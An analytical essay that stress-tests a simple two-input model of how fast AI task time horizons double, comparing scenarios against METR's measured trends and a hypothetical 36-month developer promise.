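A toy model with two inputs is enough for a complete set of scenarios. The inputs are the number of times the time horizon has to double to reach a target and how long each doubling takes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the target is five doublings away and each doubling takes four months. The baseline is then 5 × 4, or 20 months.

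Five doublings multiply the horizon by 32. A 16-hour horizon, the longest that METR's old task set could measure reliably, becomes 512 hours, or about three working months. For the stress tests, suppose a developer has promised its investors that AI will reach the target within 36 months.

### How do the inputs compare with METR's figures?

Four months is about 122 days. METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days, so five doublings would take between 18 and 26 months. The trend since 2024 is faster than four months per doubling, and the trend since 2019 is slower.

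A constant doubling time also assumes that every doubling is about equally hard, but Fithian found that doublings between 2 and 30 minutes were easier. GPT-4 started near the bottom of that range in 2023, with a horizon under four minutes, so those easier doublings might explain some of the trend's speed since then. Above that range, however, METR's estimates still rise from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, a doubling every 3.7 months. This is a weak check, because METR's interval for Opus 4.5 alone allows anything from 2.5 to 6 months, but the result still fits a doubling time of four months better than one of seven.

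Forecasters use models of almost the same form. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo estimated in August 2026 that AI made programmers twice as fast, which is a speed-up of 2. He also estimated that the speed-up minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that AI would take over coding when the speed-up reached 20. The speed-up minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The required speed-up is 32 in a fuller model from Kokotajlo's group, and changing only that number gives 25 months.

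### Four single changes

**Doubling time of seven months.** Five doublings now take 35 months, 15 more than in the baseline. *METR Time Horizons* gives a reason to expect a slowdown like this in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent speed came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Developers could increase spending on it quickly while it was a small part of their compute budgets, but once it is a large part, spending on it can't grow much faster than the budget.

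*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* extended both the four-month and seven-month trends in 2025, and the four-month trend reached one-month tasks by the end of 2027. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* used 3.5 months per doubling and calculated that reaching its target would take 23.8 months. METR's Thomas Kwa had guessed that more realistic tasks would follow the seven-month trend, which would add another two years.

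**Compute growth halves after month 12.** The assumed cause is that chip factories take longer to build. Halving means, for example, that compute grows twofold a year instead of fourfold. If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, each doubling of the horizon then takes eight months instead of four. Three doublings fit into the first year and the other two take 16 months, for a total of 28 months. This result depends heavily on the assumption of proportionality. If algorithms kept improving at their old pace, horizon growth would fall by only about a quarter and the total would be just under 23 months.

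**Raising the target fourfold** adds two doublings, so the result is again 28 months. A user might need the higher target because a 50% success rate is too low. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons but doubled at nearly the same rate, so it is reasonable to raise the target and keep the doubling time the same.

The target could also be higher depending on whose working time defines it. When Kwa and colleagues tried real software fixes from inside METR, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and AI performed about as the contractors' times would predict. If the developer had promised work that takes an experienced insider three months, the target would be 5 to 18 times as high, and AI would reach it after 29 to 37 months.

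**Each doubling is 10 percent shorter than the last.** The doublings take 4, 3.6, 3.24, 2.92 and 2.62 months, or 16.4 in total. This would happen because better AI speeds up the research that leads to the next model. METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic one, in which doubling times shrink. But the newest models in that test were from March 2025, before most of the evidence that AI was speeding up research.

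### Two delays at once

The slowdown in compute and the higher target each add eight months to the baseline on their own, so an analyst who adds the two effects gets 36 months, exactly the deadline. Running them together gives 44 months, because the horizon doubles three times in the first year and the remaining four doublings take eight months each.

The interaction is therefore eight months. It arises because both extra doublings come after month 12, when a doubling takes four months longer than it did earlier. The developer would meet the deadline with eight months to spare if only one of the problems occurred, but would miss it by eight months if both did.

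### A halt, a breaking point and a floor

For a stress test, suppose governments agree to stop development for 12 months and growth then resumes at the old rate. The target arrives after 32 months, so the promise still holds. This is a severe version of a pause, because researchers would probably learn something during it and catch up a little afterwards.

In the baseline, the timing of the halt doesn't affect when the target is reached, as long as the halt begins before then. The timing does matter if compute growth also slows at month 12. If the halt comes after that month, the target is reached after 40 months. If the halt fills the first year, all five doublings take eight months each, and the target is reached after 52 months. An analyst who combines these two runs therefore has to specify when the halt begins.

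A reverse stress test starts from the missed deadline. With five doublings to go, missing the 36-month deadline requires a doubling time above 7.2 months, or about 219 days. That threshold falls within the interval around Kwa and colleagues' original estimate, 166 to 240 days, so a return to the old trend might or might not cause a miss. Other single changes would have to be large to cause one: a halt of more than 16 months, a target more than 16 times higher, or a fall in compute growth after month 12 to below a third of its old rate.

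The last run applies the earlier three-month floor to the shrinking doubling times. The floor first takes effect at the fourth doubling and raises the result only from 16.4 to 16.8 months. For a target twenty doublings away, it raises the result from 35.1 to 61.8 months. A rough guess at the floor is therefore enough for the nearer target, but the distant one requires good evidence for the three months. However, twenty doublings from 16 hours would mean tasks of more than 8,000 working years, and it's hard to say what such a target would measure.

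### The whole set

| Assumption label | Changed input | Reason | Months to target | Difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 4 months, target 32 times today's horizon | None (baseline) | Close to METR's trend since 2023 | 20 | – |
| Doubling every 7 months | Doubling time | Reinforcement learning can no longer outgrow compute budgets | 35 | +15 |
| Compute growth halves after month 12 | Doubling time becomes 8 months | Chip factories take longer to build | 28 | +8 |
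| Target four times higher | 7 doublings instead of 5 | Users need 80 percent reliability | 28 | +8 |
| Each doubling 10 percent shorter than the last | Doubling time shrinks | AI speeds up its own development | 16.4 | −3.6 |
| Compute growth halves after month 12 and target four times higher | Two inputs | Both reasons above | 44 | +24 |
| No growth for 12 months | A halt (stress test) | Governments agree on a pause | 32 | +12 |
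| Doubling every 7.2 months | Doubling time (reverse stress test) | Longest that still meets the 36-month deadline | 36 | +16 |
| Each doubling 10 percent shorter, but at least 3 months | Shrinking doubling time with a floor | Developers need time to train and test | 16.8 | −3.2 |

### What can a reader infer?

A reader can infer how much each change, at its stated size, affects this target in this model. Most rows are later than the baseline only because the set contains more delays than speed-ups.

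Two rows with the same result can also describe different futures. The compute slowdown and the higher target both add eight months here. For a milestone ten doublings away, the higher target would still add eight months, but the compute slowdown would add 28, because each doubling after month 12 takes four months longer.

The differences also depend on how close the target is. If only three doublings remained, a doubling time of seven months would cause a delay of nine months instead of 15. The compute slowdown would cause no delay, because the target would be reached just as the slowdown began. The target could easily be that close if the true starting horizon is four times higher than the analyst thinks. Smaller corrections to the starting horizon matter less. ErnestScribbler found that taking people's failed attempts into account would raise horizons by 28 to 47 percent, which would bring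 a target fixed in hours forward by about two months.

METR's tasks mostly involve software, so reaching the target wouldn't mean that AI could do half of everything that takes a person three months. Each task is also a single coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. Within the test, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The developer's investors should therefore ask which three-month tasks AI can do.

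### Which observations would favour each row?

The horizon itself is the obvious thing to watch. The table shows how many times longer it would be than at the start.

| Assumption | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 4 months | 2.8 | 8.0 | 23 |
| Doubling every 7 months | 1.8 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| Compute growth halves after month 12 | 2.8 | 8.0 | 13 |
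| Each doubling 10 percent shorter | 2.9 | 10.5 | 51 |

Even after a year, the baseline and the seven-month row differ by a factor of only 2.4. Lee's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 13, so one new model's result can't show which row is right. Results from several models are more informative because the models take the same tests and share many of the same errors. An analyst might decide in advance that growth below fivefold after 12 months, measured across several models, counts in favour of the seven-month row.

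The measured trend could still change slope for reasons unrelated to AI. In the task set METR introduced in January 2026, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had times from people who had completed them. The other times were estimates. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the times for those tasks would be too short, and the horizons of recent models would have grown faster than the chart shows.

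Sometimes the evidence arrives quickly anyway. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits a January 2026 forecast that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, a pace between the four-month and seven-month trends. About a month later, the forecaster considered it much too conservative. METR's estimate was 12 hours in February, so the forecast allowed for only one more doubling in ten months.

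For the compute slowdown, chip orders and construction sites are better indicators than horizons. The horizon in that row matches the baseline for the whole first year, but a shortage of data centres in month 18 would show up now as a lack of construction. A signed agreement is also better evidence of a halt than a flat chart, since a few months without a record may only mean that no developer has released a new model.

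Evidence for the higher target has to come from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents working alone completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, so their 50% horizon on this work was below four hours. That is at most a quarter of the 16 hours that METR's tests had shown for Claude Mythos Preview in May. A developer that promised three months of real research work would therefore need a target at least four times higher.

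The same data also give some idea of the doubling time. In March, the agents completed 23 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35 percent of tasks twice that length. The length of task they could do at a given success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months. This favours a higher target with a doubling time below seven months, at least at low success rates. Naam found much slower growth at 80 percent success, so someone who needs reliable work should probably change both inputs. The average success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run models for users. If staff handed over more monitoring, the average would rise without any improvement in the agents.

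Progress is harder to track on work that a computer can't grade. Newsroom America reports that METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That improvement can't be converted into a number of doublings, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

To conclude that doubling times are shrinking, the analyst needs to see several doublings in a row, each shorter than the last, because the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic could also be a single jump. If the pace of horizon growth rose 1.9-fold once and stayed there, each doubling would take 2.1 months and the target would arrive after about 10.5 months, sooner than in any row of the set. If each doubling instead took 10 percent less time than the last, the pace would be only about 1.4 times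 as fast after a year.

The best assumption about future doubling times also depends on what caused the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR was confident that training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express, but spending on experiments and staff could still have contributed. If spending is the main cause, doubling times will stop shrinking once budgets stop growing faster, and a shorter constant doubling time would be the better assumption. Doubling times could keep shrinking even with steady budgets if the main cause is AI's own research.
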